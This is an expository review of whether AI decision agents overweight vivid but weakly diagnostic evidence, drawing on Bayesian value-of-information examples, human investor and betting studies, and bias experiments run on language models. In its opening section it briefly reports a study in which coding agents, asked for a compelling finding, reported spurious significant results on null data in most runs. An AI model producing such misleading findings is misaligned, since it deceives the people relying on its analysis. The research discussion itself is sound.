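# Do AI Decision Agents Overweight Vivid but Weakly Predictive Evidence?

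## What it means to overweight weak evidence

A language model agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web or ordering a medical test, and uses the results in its next step. A chatbot without tools answers from the text a user gives it, whereas an agent largely chooses which pages, files and test results it sees, and its conclusions depend on those choices. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) describe this pattern in data analysis, where an agent inspects the data, chooses variables, fits a few models and looks at the results before choosing which model to report. They gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. The request invited that outcome, but the experiment still shows how much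 a conclusion can depend on what an agent decides to look at and keep.

Human investors and bettors often give too much weight to evidence that is prominent or easy to get, and too little to evidence that predicts better but is harder to get. AI agents that trade, forecast, triage patients and run experiments face the same choice between the evidence at hand and better evidence. Extra reasoning does not remove the problem. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) gives the example of a Rubik's Cube behind a screen that shows one face at a time. An agent can reason correctly about the visible face and still choose a bad move, because the move depends on stickers it cannot see.

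Stating the question exactly takes a few terms. Salience is how strongly a piece of evidence draws attention through its position, vividness, recency or familiarity, whatever it is worth as evidence. Diagnosticity is how well the evidence separates the hypotheses in play. Its measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, and the further the ratio lies from 1, the more the evidence should move anyone. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs before anyone considers evidence about the particular case. An agent overweights a piece of evidence when it moves a belief or a choice further than the likelihood ratio warrants. ("Belief" here means a probability that the model states, or that a researcher infers from its actions or its internal activations.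 The word implies nothing about consciousness.)

Salience and diagnosticity can come apart completely, and the trouble starts when an agent lets the one stand in for the other.

### A venture, a news story and an audit

Suppose a venture succeeds with probability 0.30, and investing in it gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 50 if it fails. A glowing news story is free to read and appears for 60% of ventures that will succeed and 40% of those that will fail, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. An audit costs 5, and 90% of ventures that will succeed pass it, compared with 15% of those that will fail, so its likelihood ratio is 6. The story is more salient than the audit but is weaker evidence.

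Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after any signal. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds of success are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The story raises them to 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64, a probability of 0.39. A passed audit alone raises them to 0.43 × 6 = 2.57, a probability of 0.72.

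A signal's value depends on how the agent would act on it. At a belief of $p$, investing yields $150p - 50$ on average, so it is worthwhile only when $p$ is above one third. With no signal, investing loses 5 on average, so the agent should stay out and earn nothing. With the story, the agent invests in the 46% of ventures that get one and earns an average of 8.7 on each, or 4 per venture across all ventures. With the audit, it invests in the 37.5% that pass and earns an average of 58 on each, or 21.75 per venture across all ventures, which falls to 16.75 after paying for the audit.

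These figures are the signals' value of information, the expected gain from deciding after seeing a signal instead of before. The rule for using it goes back to Ronald Howard in 1966, and Liu and colleagues restate it for agents. The agent should choose among the available ways of getting more evidence and committing now, which is always possible at zero cost, by taking the option whose expected improvement in the later decision, minus its cost, is largest.

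Evidence can be diagnostic and still have no value. If only 20% of ventures succeeded, the story would have the same likelihood ratio of 1.5 but would raise the probability of success only to 0.27, still below one third, so it could never change the decision and would be worth nothing. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* states the general principle that information has no instrumental value if it does not affect a choice. Even at the original base rate, the story is worth nothing to an agent that buys the audit, because that agent should invest after a pass and stay out after a fail whether or not it has the story.

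Suppose the agent treats the story as if its ratio were 6, so that a good write-up counts as much as a passed audit. Its belief rises to 0.72, when it should be 0.39. At 0.72, the agent expects to earn 58 by investing at once and 62.7, before the audit's price, by investing only if the audit passes. It therefore values the audit at 4.7 and declines to pay 5 for it. At the correct belief of 0.39, the audit is worth about 22, because investing at once earns 8.7 on average and investing only after a pass earns 30.7.

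Once the agent has skipped the audit, investing is the right choice, because 0.39 is above one third. The entire loss comes from skipping the audit, and it is about 17 for each venture with a story, or 7.8 averaged over all ventures. The agent would have done better without the story, because it would then have bought the audit every time and earned 16.75. On average, free information can never hurt an agent that follows Bayes' rule, but it can hurt one that overweights the information.

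### Grether's regression

The economist David Grether supplied the standard way to measure such errors. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, wanted to test the claim of psychologists that people ignore base rates (his data bore it out for inexperienced or unpaid subjects and less clearly for the rest). Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum, and each term can then have its own weight:

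$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = a\,\ln(\text{prior odds}) + b\,\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

Researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from many judgments, usually with a constant and an error term added. Bayes' rule is the case where $a$ and $b$ both equal 1. When $a$ is below 1, the agent treats the base rate as less informative than it is, an error called base-rate neglect. The agent infers too little from the evidence when $b$ is below 1 and too much when $b$ is above 1. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) uses $d$ for $a$ and $c$ for $b$, while *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses $\alpha$ for $a$ and $\beta$ for $b$.

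Reading a ratio of 1.5 as 6 is a gross error, equivalent to $b$ = ln 6 / ln 1.5, or about 4.4. Laboratory estimates for people are mostly far lower, and Benjamin's pooled figure of 0.20 is well under 1. *Belief Bias Identification (2024)* is an exception because its weight on the evidence is above 1, at 2.196, with a weight of 0.681 on the base rate. The table applies several pairs of weights to the venture example, assuming that the agent reads the audit correctly.

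| $a$ | $b$ | Belief after the story | Audit's value at that belief | Buys at a price of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 22.0 | yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 24.4 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 11.0 | yes |
| 0.681 | 2.196 | 0.58 | 12.2 | yes |
| 1 | 4.42 | 0.72 | 4.7 | no |
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.72 | 4.7 | no |

At a price of 5, the agent skips the audit only if its belief exceeds 0.71, so moderate overweighting does no harm here. This threshold falls as the price rises, and at a price of 15 it would be 0.52. The agents in the third and fourth rows would then also skip the audit, while one that follows Bayes' rule would still buy it.

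The last two rows also show that the error cannot be identified from a single belief. An agent at 0.72 may have greatly overweighted the story, or it may have ignored the base rate and overweighted the story somewhat. Benjamin explains how experimenters separate the two. If both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the log prior odds are zero, so $a$ drops out and any error in the belief comes from $b$. If the evidence is worthless, with a ratio of 1, $b$ drops out and any error comes from $a$.

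A single value of $b$ applies to all signals, but an agent may overweight a weak signal and underweight a strong one. For example, an agent that treats both the story and a passed audit as evidence with a ratio of 3 has a $b$ of 2.7 for the story and 0.6 for the audit. A line fitted to both points with no constant has a slope of about 0.7. A researcher who looked only at that slope would conclude that the agent infers too little, and would miss that it overweights the story.

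Estimates for language models fall on both sides of 1. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem? (2025)* found that every model it tested moved less than the theorem requires. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change (2025)* found a model that moved 2.58 times as far as an ideal Bayesian observer when advice contradicted its answer, but only about 1.1 times as far when advice agreed. These ratios compare changes in confidence, so they are closely related to $b$ but not the same quantity. It therefore seems unwise to talk about a model's $b$ without naming the kind of evidence.

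The regression also has no term for salience. Grether's version included indicator variables for samples whose proportions exactly matched one of the two hypotheses, to test whether such samples had extra influence. An indicator for prominent evidence could be added in the same way. The cleanest test holds the likelihood ratio fixed and varies only the prominence, so any difference in belief is due to salience.

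### Search, belief and choice

An agent that makes a bad investment may have searched poorly for evidence, updated its beliefs incorrectly, or chosen badly given its beliefs. The final decision alone rarely shows which mistake it made.

In search, the agent fails to get evidence that was worth its price. It might read the story correctly and arrive at 0.39, but never ask for the audit. We can call this an error only if we know the agent had the budget to get the evidence. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause (2026)* ensures this by giving agents that investigate invented organisms enough budget to test each gene at least once. An agent that skips a revealing experiment therefore does so by choice.

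An agent makes an updating error when it has the evidence but moves its belief too far or not far enough. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains (2026)* found that all models on all datasets overreacted to incoming data. The models chose batches of experiments, and the researchers estimated their beliefs both from their written reasoning and from the experiments the models proposed. The two estimates agreed closely. The overreaction rules out the rival explanation that the models clung to their prior knowledge and ignored the data.

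An agent can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still overweight evidence if it misjudges the likelihood ratio. The venture example gives the agent the 60% and 40% figures, but real news stories come without such numbers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs (2026)* describes a forecasting agent that applies Bayes' rule in log-odds form. Asking the model directly for the log of the likelihood ratio produced inflated weights, often with the wrong sign, and did uniformly worse than scoring the evidence separately under each outcome.

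When the overweighting is in choice, the agent's belief is right but its action does not follow from it. An agent that has read the story and then seen the venture fail its audit should put the chance of success at 0.07. If it says so and invests anyway, it loses 39 on average, and no improvement in its beliefs would help. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for gaps of this kind in three open-weight models that played matrix games, a variant of poker and a game of hidden identities. They trained linear models to predict the hidden state of the game, such as an opponent's card, from the language model's internal activations. These predictions were mostly more accurate than what the model said when asked, though they were biased towards the first and the most recent observations, which is salience by position. Acting optimally on them would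 have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. The models are small by current standards (the largest has 70 billion parameters), so the size of the gap may not carry over to stronger ones, but the method of separating belief from action does.

An error in updating can look like an error in deciding whether to search. The agent that declines the audit at a belief of 0.72 seems to search too little, but declining is correct given that belief, so telling it to search harder would not fix its updating. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes the same mechanism in experimental design, where an agent picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain. The agent computes that gain from its current beliefs, so any updating mistake carries over into its choice of later experiments. The paper therefore compares each agent with two ideal reasoners. One updates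 correctly on the experiments the agent chose, which isolates the updating errors. The other also chooses its own experiments, which measures the total loss from the agent's mistakes. In a similar finding about people, *Belief updating and the demand for information* (Ambuehl and Li, 2018) reports that subjects undervalued high-quality information, mainly because of how they updated.

*Seen Is Set in Stone (2026)* cites work showing the reverse pattern, in which agents find useful information in their environment but often do not use it. How well an agent searches therefore proves little about the decision that follows. Liu and colleagues propose testing separately whether an agent can use evidence and whether it recognises that it needs it. One condition gives the agent the needed evidence-gathering action explicitly, while the other makes the same action available without saying when to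 use it. An agent that succeeds only in the explicit condition can use the evidence but does not recognise that it needs it.

### When stopping at the story is right

If the audit cost 25, the agent should read the free story, skip the audit and invest, because the audit would be worth only about 22 after the story. If instead 65% of ventures succeeded, the story would raise the probability to 0.74 and the audit would be worth 3.9, so skipping it at a price of 5 would again be correct. *Calibrate-Then-Act (2026)* makes the general point that, for agents that pay for each tool call, prior uncertainty and cost together determine how much exploration is best. Cost includes more than money. Liu and colleagues note that a single number for it stands in for several costs, and that privacy and safety may work better as fixed limits. Observing can also close off options, and *Seen Is Set in Stone*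 builds test worlds in which an observation sometimes has negative value for that reason.

A preference for prominent evidence therefore does not prove an error. One agent may skip an audit because it isn't worth its price of 25, while another skips an audit priced at 5 because it has misread a news story. A log of their actions would look the same. At a price of 25, even the agent that misread the story is right to skip the audit, so a researcher would have to ask about its beliefs to find the mistake. To establish overweighting, a researcher needs the likelihood ratios, the payoffs and the price of looking further, and preferably the agent's stated probability before it acts.

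## How human investors and bettors weigh evidence

Psychologists have mostly studied how people weigh evidence by using coins and cards, because anyone can calculate their likelihood ratios, while nobody knows the exact ratio for a real news story. In their 1992 paper, *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky used coins to distinguish the strength of evidence, or how extreme it looks, from its weight, or how much it deserves trust. The share of heads in a sample and the warmth of a letter of recommendation are examples of strength, while the sample's size and the letter writer's credibility are examples of weight. Griffin and Tversky argued that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight. People should then be overconfident when striking evidence rests on little data, and underconfident when a large body of data favors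 one conclusion only slightly.

### Three spins against seventeen

In one of the experiments, a spun coin lands on one side three times in five and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Sixteen Stanford students saw samples of spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads, with a $20 prize for the most accurate. The figures below come from the manuscript of the paper that Tversky (1990) attached to *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force's research office.

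Each head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. With $h$ heads and $t$ tails,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = 1.5^{\,h-t}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. Three heads and no tails give a ratio of 1.5³, about 3.4, and a probability of 77%. Ten heads and seven tails also differ by three, so they give the same probability. The students' median answer was 85% for the first sample and 59.5% for the second.

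In terms of Grether's regression, the students' $b$ was about 1.4 for three heads in three spins and about 0.3 for ten heads in seventeen, although the two samples have the same likelihood ratio. Across all the samples, their answers responded almost six times as much to the proportion of heads as to the number of spins, whereas Bayes' rule gives the two equal influence. For a sample of nineteen heads and fourteen tails, the correct answer was 88%, but the students' median answer was 60%.

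A second experiment in the manuscript bears more directly on diagnosticity, which depends on how well the evidence fits each of two hypotheses. Fifty students saw, among other samples, nine heads in twelve spins and judged whether the coin was a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct answer was 72% and the median answer was 75%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads only 25% of the time, the correct answer was 99.8%, but the median rose only to 80%. The students seem to have considered how well nine heads fitted the 60% coin, but barely considered how badly the sample fitted the alternative.

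In *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) studied the distinction between strength and weight in laboratory markets and found effects on confidence, trading, prices and wealth. Griffin and Tversky did not try to explain why strength dominates weight. Two more recent theories propose explanations for why people misjudge evidence, but they disagree about what kind of error it is.

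### Knowing the direction but not the amount

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) observe that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but not how far. For example, people know that a good poll raises a candidate's chances, but not by how much. The authors measure the correct amount by the size of the log likelihood ratio, $S = |\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})|$, which they call signal strength. This is not the same as Griffin and Tversky's strength. The samples of three and seventeen spins have the same $S$ but differ in Griffin and Tversky's strength.

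In their model, a person sees the direction of a signal correctly and forms a rough estimate of $S$ that is right on average. Since she knows the estimate is rough, she shades it towards the strength she would expect from a signal of that kind. Someone with no idea of the amount would move the same middling distance for every piece of news, which is too far for weak news and not far enough for strong news. A better estimate shrinks both errors but does not remove them. With the log-normal distributions that the economists assume, the average perceived strength is

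$$\hat S = k\,S^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

The exponent $\beta$ is the variance of true (log) strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the person's estimation noise, so it approaches 1 as her estimates become exact. The weight she puts on a signal is $\hat S/S$, which is Grether's $b$ except that it falls as the signal gets stronger.

The first test used 500 online participants and two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. The economists varied the mix of suits to produce 16 signal strengths, including some far weaker than earlier experimenters had tried. People put more than twice the correct weight on the weakest signals and about two thirds of the correct weight on the strongest. The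 fitted values were $k$ = 0.88 and $\beta$ = 0.76, which imply the following averages.

| True likelihood ratio | Weight on the signal | Ratio the average person acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 2.26 | 1.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 1.56 |
| 1.8 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 7.6 |

On average, participants infer too much from evidence with a ratio below about 1.8, the point where a card identifies its deck correctly 64% of the time, and too little from evidence with a higher ratio. In the venture example, the news story has a ratio of 1.5 and the audit has a ratio of 6. The average participant would overweight the story by only 9%, far too little to make an investor skip the audit at a price of 5. The participant would make a larger error with the audit, treating its ratio as 3.9 instead of 6.

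Participants were not guessing, since 96% answered exactly 50% when both decks had the same mix of suits. Errors were larger among people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking, and they shrank with practice. In a follow-up with another 500 people, the economists also varied the base rate. The pattern held, with a crossing point at 68%, and base-rate neglect was modest.

Because card problems resemble a maths exam, the next experiment asked 500 basketball fans about an imaginary professional game. The fans saw the score, the time left and the correct probability of a win, then updated that probability after each of four possessions. A basket is weak evidence of the final result if it comes in the first quarter and strong evidence if it comes in the fourth. The correct updates came from a calculator built on past games. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct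 weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of the correct weight, switching from overweighting to underweighting in the third quarter. The curve fitted to their answers puts that switch at a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, well below the 1.8 of the card experiment. The 64% figure is therefore not a constant of human judgment, which fits the model, since people shade towards whatever strength seems typical of the setting.

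### The same pattern in betting and option prices

In real markets, nobody can observe the correct probability. Augenblick and colleagues get around this with a property of Bayes' rule. They define the movement of a belief $p$ as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as $p(1-p)$. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the source of the news. A price that goes from 50 cents to 53 and back to 50 has a movement of 0.0018 but no change in uncertainty. This can happen once to someone who follows Bayes' rule, but if movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average over thousands of contracts, traders are overreacting.

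The time left until an outcome is known is a proxy for the strength of news, because today's news is stronger evidence about tomorrow's index level than about the level three months away. The betting data cover more than 5 million transaction prices from about 260,000 events in five sports on the exchange Betfair. The financial data are prices of S&P 500 index options from 1996 to 2018, which imply probabilities for the index's future level.

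In all five sports, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty early in games and dropped below it later. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans in the experiment switched. Option prices swung back and forth for months while uncertainty hardly fell, and the relation reversed roughly ten trading days before expiry. These data are prices, not individual beliefs, and other errors can produce similar patterns. Base-rate neglect, for example, also tends to produce excess movement. The market results are therefore weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments are, but they show that the pattern persists when money is at stake.

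### Why this is not a claim that people overreact

Most of the laboratory estimates in Benjamin's survey put the weight people give to evidence below 1, meaning they infer too little from it, so people don't simply overreact to evidence of every strength. But in the surveyed experiments where people saw one symmetric signal, the likelihood ratio was never below 1.5. Experimenters had studied the range of signal strengths where people infer too little and had hardly studied weaker signals.

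Misjudging the strength of evidence also affects how much information people buy. In another part of the card experiment, participants chose how many signals to buy, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones relative to what the information was worth to them.

The model does not account for prominence, though. It assumes that people attend to the signal and that their estimates of its strength are unbiased. Augenblick and colleagues list cases where these assumptions fail, such as when people ignore very weak news or systematically misread its strength. When people are also unsure of the signal's direction, the model predicts underinference. A glowing news story that seems much more informative than it is would count as a systematic misreading, and explaining it requires a theory of attention.

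### Urns and taxicabs

Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) propose in *How People Use Statistics* that a person judging a hypothesis represents it by its salient features and uses only the statistics attached to those features. In a typical problem, one feature is how likely the hypothesis was from the start, given by the base rate, and another is how well it matches the signal, given by the likelihood. Someone who attends only to the match will leave out the base rate, even when it is stated. In this account, a feature draws attention when it sharply favours one hypothesis over the other (contrast) or when the problem's wording emphasises it (prominence).

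One experiment gave two groups the same numbers in different words. In one version, a computer picks urn A with probability 25% and urn B with probability 75%. Urn A holds 80% green balls and urn B 20%, and the ball drawn is green. In the other version, 25% of a city's taxis are Green and 75% are Blue, and a witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time reports that the taxi in a hit-and-run accident was Green. In both versions the likelihood ratio is 4, and the correct probability that the ball came from urn A, or that the taxi was Green, is 0.57.

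The average answer to the urn problem was 52%, a slight underreaction, but hardly anyone gave that answer. Many people answered 25%, the base rate, while others answered 80% or 50%. In the taxi version, many more people answered about 80%, and the average became an overreaction. When the same people saw both versions, a good part of the shift came from people who switched from one of these answers to another.

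This is close to the clean test of salience, because only the description changes. Further experiments support the explanation. Rewording the likelihood to stress whether the signal matches the hypothesis raised measured attention to the match and the share of answers near the likelihood. Bordalo and colleagues report that this explains almost all of the gap between the urn and taxi problems.

The clusters also make Grether's regression misleading. A person who answers 80% here has ignored the base rate and weighted the signal correctly, so her $a$ is 0 and her $b$ is 1. For a person who answers 25%, the values are reversed. A regression on the pooled answers would give fractional values for both weights, which describe neither person. Augenblick and colleagues, whose experiments produced answers spread smoothly around the average, suggest that clusters appear when a problem offers only a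 few salient components, and smooth errors when people must estimate something complicated. Both accounts may well be right for their own kind of problem, in which case a researcher needs the whole distribution of answers to know which applies.

### What investors look at before they buy

Before investors can weigh the evidence about a share, they must decide which of several thousand shares to look at. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean showed in *All That Glitters* (2008) that individual investors tend to be net buyers of shares that catch their attention, meaning those in the news, with unusually heavy trading, or with an extreme price move the day before. They explained that buyers can choose from the whole market, so attention narrows the field. Attention matters less in selling because most individuals sell only shares they already own, a list short enough to consider in full. Trading agents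 that buy whatever a screen displays would show the same pattern.

Attention-driven buying need not involve misreading evidence. An investor could judge each share she examines perfectly and still hold a poor portfolio because she never examined the others, which is an error in search, in the terms used earlier.

Laarits and Wurgler (2025), in *The Research Behavior of Individual Investors*, used browser records from an approximately representative sample to study how individual investors do research. The median investor spent about six minutes per trade researching the share they traded, mostly just before trading, and the mean was about half an hour. Research on all shares took longer, with a median of more than half an hour per trade in an earlier draft of the paper. Investors spent the most time on price charts, followed by analysts' opinions, and showed little interest in standard measures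 of risk. Their interest in a share closely followed the size of the company.

According to CXO Advisory's *Snap-judgment Trading by Individuals?*, a summary of the study, the records cover 484 households and 2,911 trades over four months of 2007. That was before people traded on their phones, so habits may have changed. Price charts are easy to find and read. Still, six minutes of research may have been enough, since browser records do not show whether more time would have led to better trades.

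### Bets on longshots

Betting gives a cleaner measure because every bet is eventually won or lost. The favorite-longshot bias is the finding that bets on unlikely outcomes earn lower average returns than bets on likely ones. This looks like a clear case of people overrating a vivid possibility.

The largest recent test is *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), which covers 588 million trades on Polymarket, a website where people buy tokens that pay one dollar if a stated event occurs. When every market counts equally, tokens bought for less than 10 cents lost 6.3% and tokens bought at 90 cents or more gained about 0.3%. A 6.3% loss on a token bought at 8 cents means that it wins about 7.5% of the time, instead of the 8% its price implies. When every dollar counts equally, the loss on tokens under 10 cents rises to about 19%, but the confidence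 interval includes zero.

Polymarket lists related questions under one event, so a presidential election has a separate market for each candidate. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe pooled the purchases within each event and weighted every event equally, the result reversed and longshots gained 4.1%. Events with many markets tend to have worse longshot returns, and counting by market gives those events more weight. The bias was robust in cryptocurrency and politics markets, but longshots in sports made money under both of the main calculations. The bias seems to exist in some markets rather than in betting generally.

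Misperception of the odds is only one possible explanation for the longshot bias. Bettors may know the odds but have a taste for small chances of large prizes. Differences in information among traders, or market features such as fees, could also produce the bias. The Polymarket data weaken several of these explanations. Longshot losses appeared at every level of trading experience, in markets without reported fees, and where sellers needed less cash to take the other side of the bet. The losses were also not confined to a fixed group of bad judges. The tenth of accounts that had favored longshots most in the past made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, yet their returns were about the same as everyone else's. Misperception and taste remain hard to separate, since either could explain a price of 8 cents for a 7.5% chance.

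Even if bettors do overrate longshots, this favorite-longshot bias is not direct evidence that people give vivid signals too much weight, because giving evidence too little weight can produce the same bias. Suppose a bettor starts by giving two teams equal chances, and the evidence should lower one team's chance to 5%. If she gives that evidence only 0.8 of its proper weight, she will put the chance at 8.7% and overpay for the longshot. Augenblick and colleagues note that, from an even starting point, a standard formula for distorted probabilities is mathematically identical to underweighting evidence by a constant factor.

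### When following a famous investor pays

People can't read everything, so they need some rule for choosing what to read. If prominent sources are also reasonably good, following them can be the best use of limited time. Economists call this rational inattention.

*The Buffett Effect* (Smolinski and Saridevi, 2026) tested the idea on the share purchases of well-known fund managers. Large US funds must publicly disclose their holdings every quarter. The study compared 24 funds with recognisable managers, such as Warren Buffett and Bill Ackman, to 24 similar funds with obscure managers, from 2000 to 2025. Shares that a recognisable manager had newly bought earned an extra return around the filing date, and the extra return grew with the manager's fame, measured by Wikipedia page views and news mentions.

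Three mechanisms could explain this. If fame brings a disclosure to more people, there should be more trades. If fame makes the disclosure more credible, each trade should be larger. If people copy mindlessly, the price should fall back once investors realize that the purchase carried no information, as earlier work found for the commentator Jim Cramer's television tips. Smolinski and Saridevi found more trades, not larger ones, and many of them were imitation by retail investors. The effect was strongest in small, thinly researched companies. A portfolio that copied the most famous managers earned excess returns that lasted for months and did not reverse. Smolinski and Saridevi conclude that fame directs scarce attention to disclosures that contain real information.

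That is good evidence against mindless copying, but it has two weaknesses. The effect was concentrated among the best-known managers, and only five of the 24 scored 1 or more on the fame index. The index also averages page views and news mentions over much of the same period as the returns it is meant to explain. A manager may be famous partly because their purchases did well in 2005, which would make copying famous managers look better in hindsight than it did at the time.

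The result also fits an account in which investors search by salience and miss useful evidence. Earlier studies that Smolinski and Saridevi cite found that copying ordinary funds' disclosures is profitable too. If an obscure manager's filing is as informative as Buffett's, choosing filings by fame saves time but leaves equally good evidence unread. Trading records don't show whether people also overweight the famous filing once they have read it.

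## Classic bias experiments repeated on language models

Many of the experiments that established human biases consist of a short written question, so a researcher can put the same question to a language model and compare its answers with people's. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, did this with sixteen questions and twelve models. They tested a large model, a smaller version and an older model from each of four families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The large models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. All twelve models are now old, with GPT-3.5 Turbo dating from 2022 and the rest from 2023 or 2024. None has a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

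### Rational beliefs, human preferences

Ten of the questions test beliefs. One describes two hospitals, with about 45 and 15 births a day, and asks which recorded more days when over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller one did, because small samples vary more, but people tend to say there is no difference. The other six questions test preferences. In one, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. It then receives $2,000 instead and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both times the safe option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people choose the safe option in the first case and gamble in the second.

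Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times and sorted the answers as rational, human-like (making the error most people make) or other. A rational answer follows Bayes' rule on belief questions and expected utility theory on preference questions. Under expected utility theory, a gamble's value depends only on the amounts of wealth a person could end up with and their probabilities. The table counts the questions on which a clear majority of a large model's answers fell into one category.

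| Model | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) | Preference questions answered as people do (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

The large models were more likely to answer belief questions rationally, by 41 percentage points compared with the older models and 24 points compared with the smaller ones. But they were less likely to answer preference questions rationally, by 23 and 33 points respectively. Compared with GPT models, Gemini models gave human-like answers to preference questions 17 points more often, and Llama models gave rational answers to belief questions 25 points less often. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve its statistical reasoning, but they did not test either idea.

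This result seems encouraging about larger models, since overweighting evidence is usually an error of belief. However, one of the preference questions tests salience. A shopper can save $5 on a calculator by driving five minutes to another branch of a store, and people are more willing to drive when the calculator costs $15 than when it costs $125. The price is an irrelevant cue, a detail that changes neither the payoffs nor the probabilities. GPT-4 gave the human answer 81% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave it every time.

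The comparison rests on only ten belief questions and six preference questions. On most of them a large model gave the same kind of answer all 100 times, so the repeats mainly measure its consistency. The size comparison is also uncertain for GPT. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but they list no parameter count for it, and it scores higher than GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test in their table.

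A bigger worry is that the questions are famous. Bini and colleagues kept most of them close to the original wording, including the one that asks whether Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Textbooks and websites have printed that question for decades, usually with the right answer and an explanation of the error. The anchoring question has a related weakness. It shows a random number and then asks what percentage of African countries belong to the United Nations, apparently meaning Africa's share of the members. A model that remembers the figure has no uncertain estimate for the random number to influence.

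### When a description displaces the base rate

The base-rate question describes Jack, a careful, conservative man who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. In one version, his description was drawn at random from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and in the other, from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. People give him about the same chance of being an engineer in both versions. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered rationally in all 100 attempts.

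Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, got nearly the opposite result from some of the same models with a less familiar story. In the story, either 75 or 25 of 100 professors were computer scientists, and the rest taught humanities. The model read a description of one of them, Jason, and estimated the probability that he was a computer scientist.

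Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a personality sketch, but this design does not need it. The prior odds are 3 in one version and 1/3 in the other, and the sketch should multiply both by the same ratio. The odds in the first answer should therefore be nine times the odds in the second, whatever the sketch contains. In Grether's regression the evidence term cancels out in the same way, which leaves the weight on the base rate:

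$$a = \frac{\ln(\text{ratio of the two posterior odds})}{\ln 9}$$

The table applies this formula to Li and Rui's averages. People in the original studies saw sets of 70 and 30, so the denominator for their results is ln 5.44.

| | Bland description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
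| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

When the description was bland, most of the models used the base rate almost perfectly and far better than people. When it was stereotyped, they nearly ignored the base rate, and all but one of the twelve results were worse than the human figure. GPT-4 gave Jason a 79% chance of being a computer scientist when 25% of the professors were, and 82% when 75% were. Under Bayes' rule, the first answer implies a likelihood ratio of about 11 for the description, and the second implies about 1.5.

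This is the clearest case so far of vivid evidence displacing a plain statistic, even though the statistic was in the prompt. GPT-4 probably got a perfect score on Jack because its training data must have contained many copies of the problem, and because Bini and colleagues put both versions into one prompt, where only the share of engineers changes. Li and Rui's prompt gave one share at a time. Changing a single word in their prompt, such as "indicate" to "compute", could also restore the correct calculation, so the models could do it but did not with the original wording.

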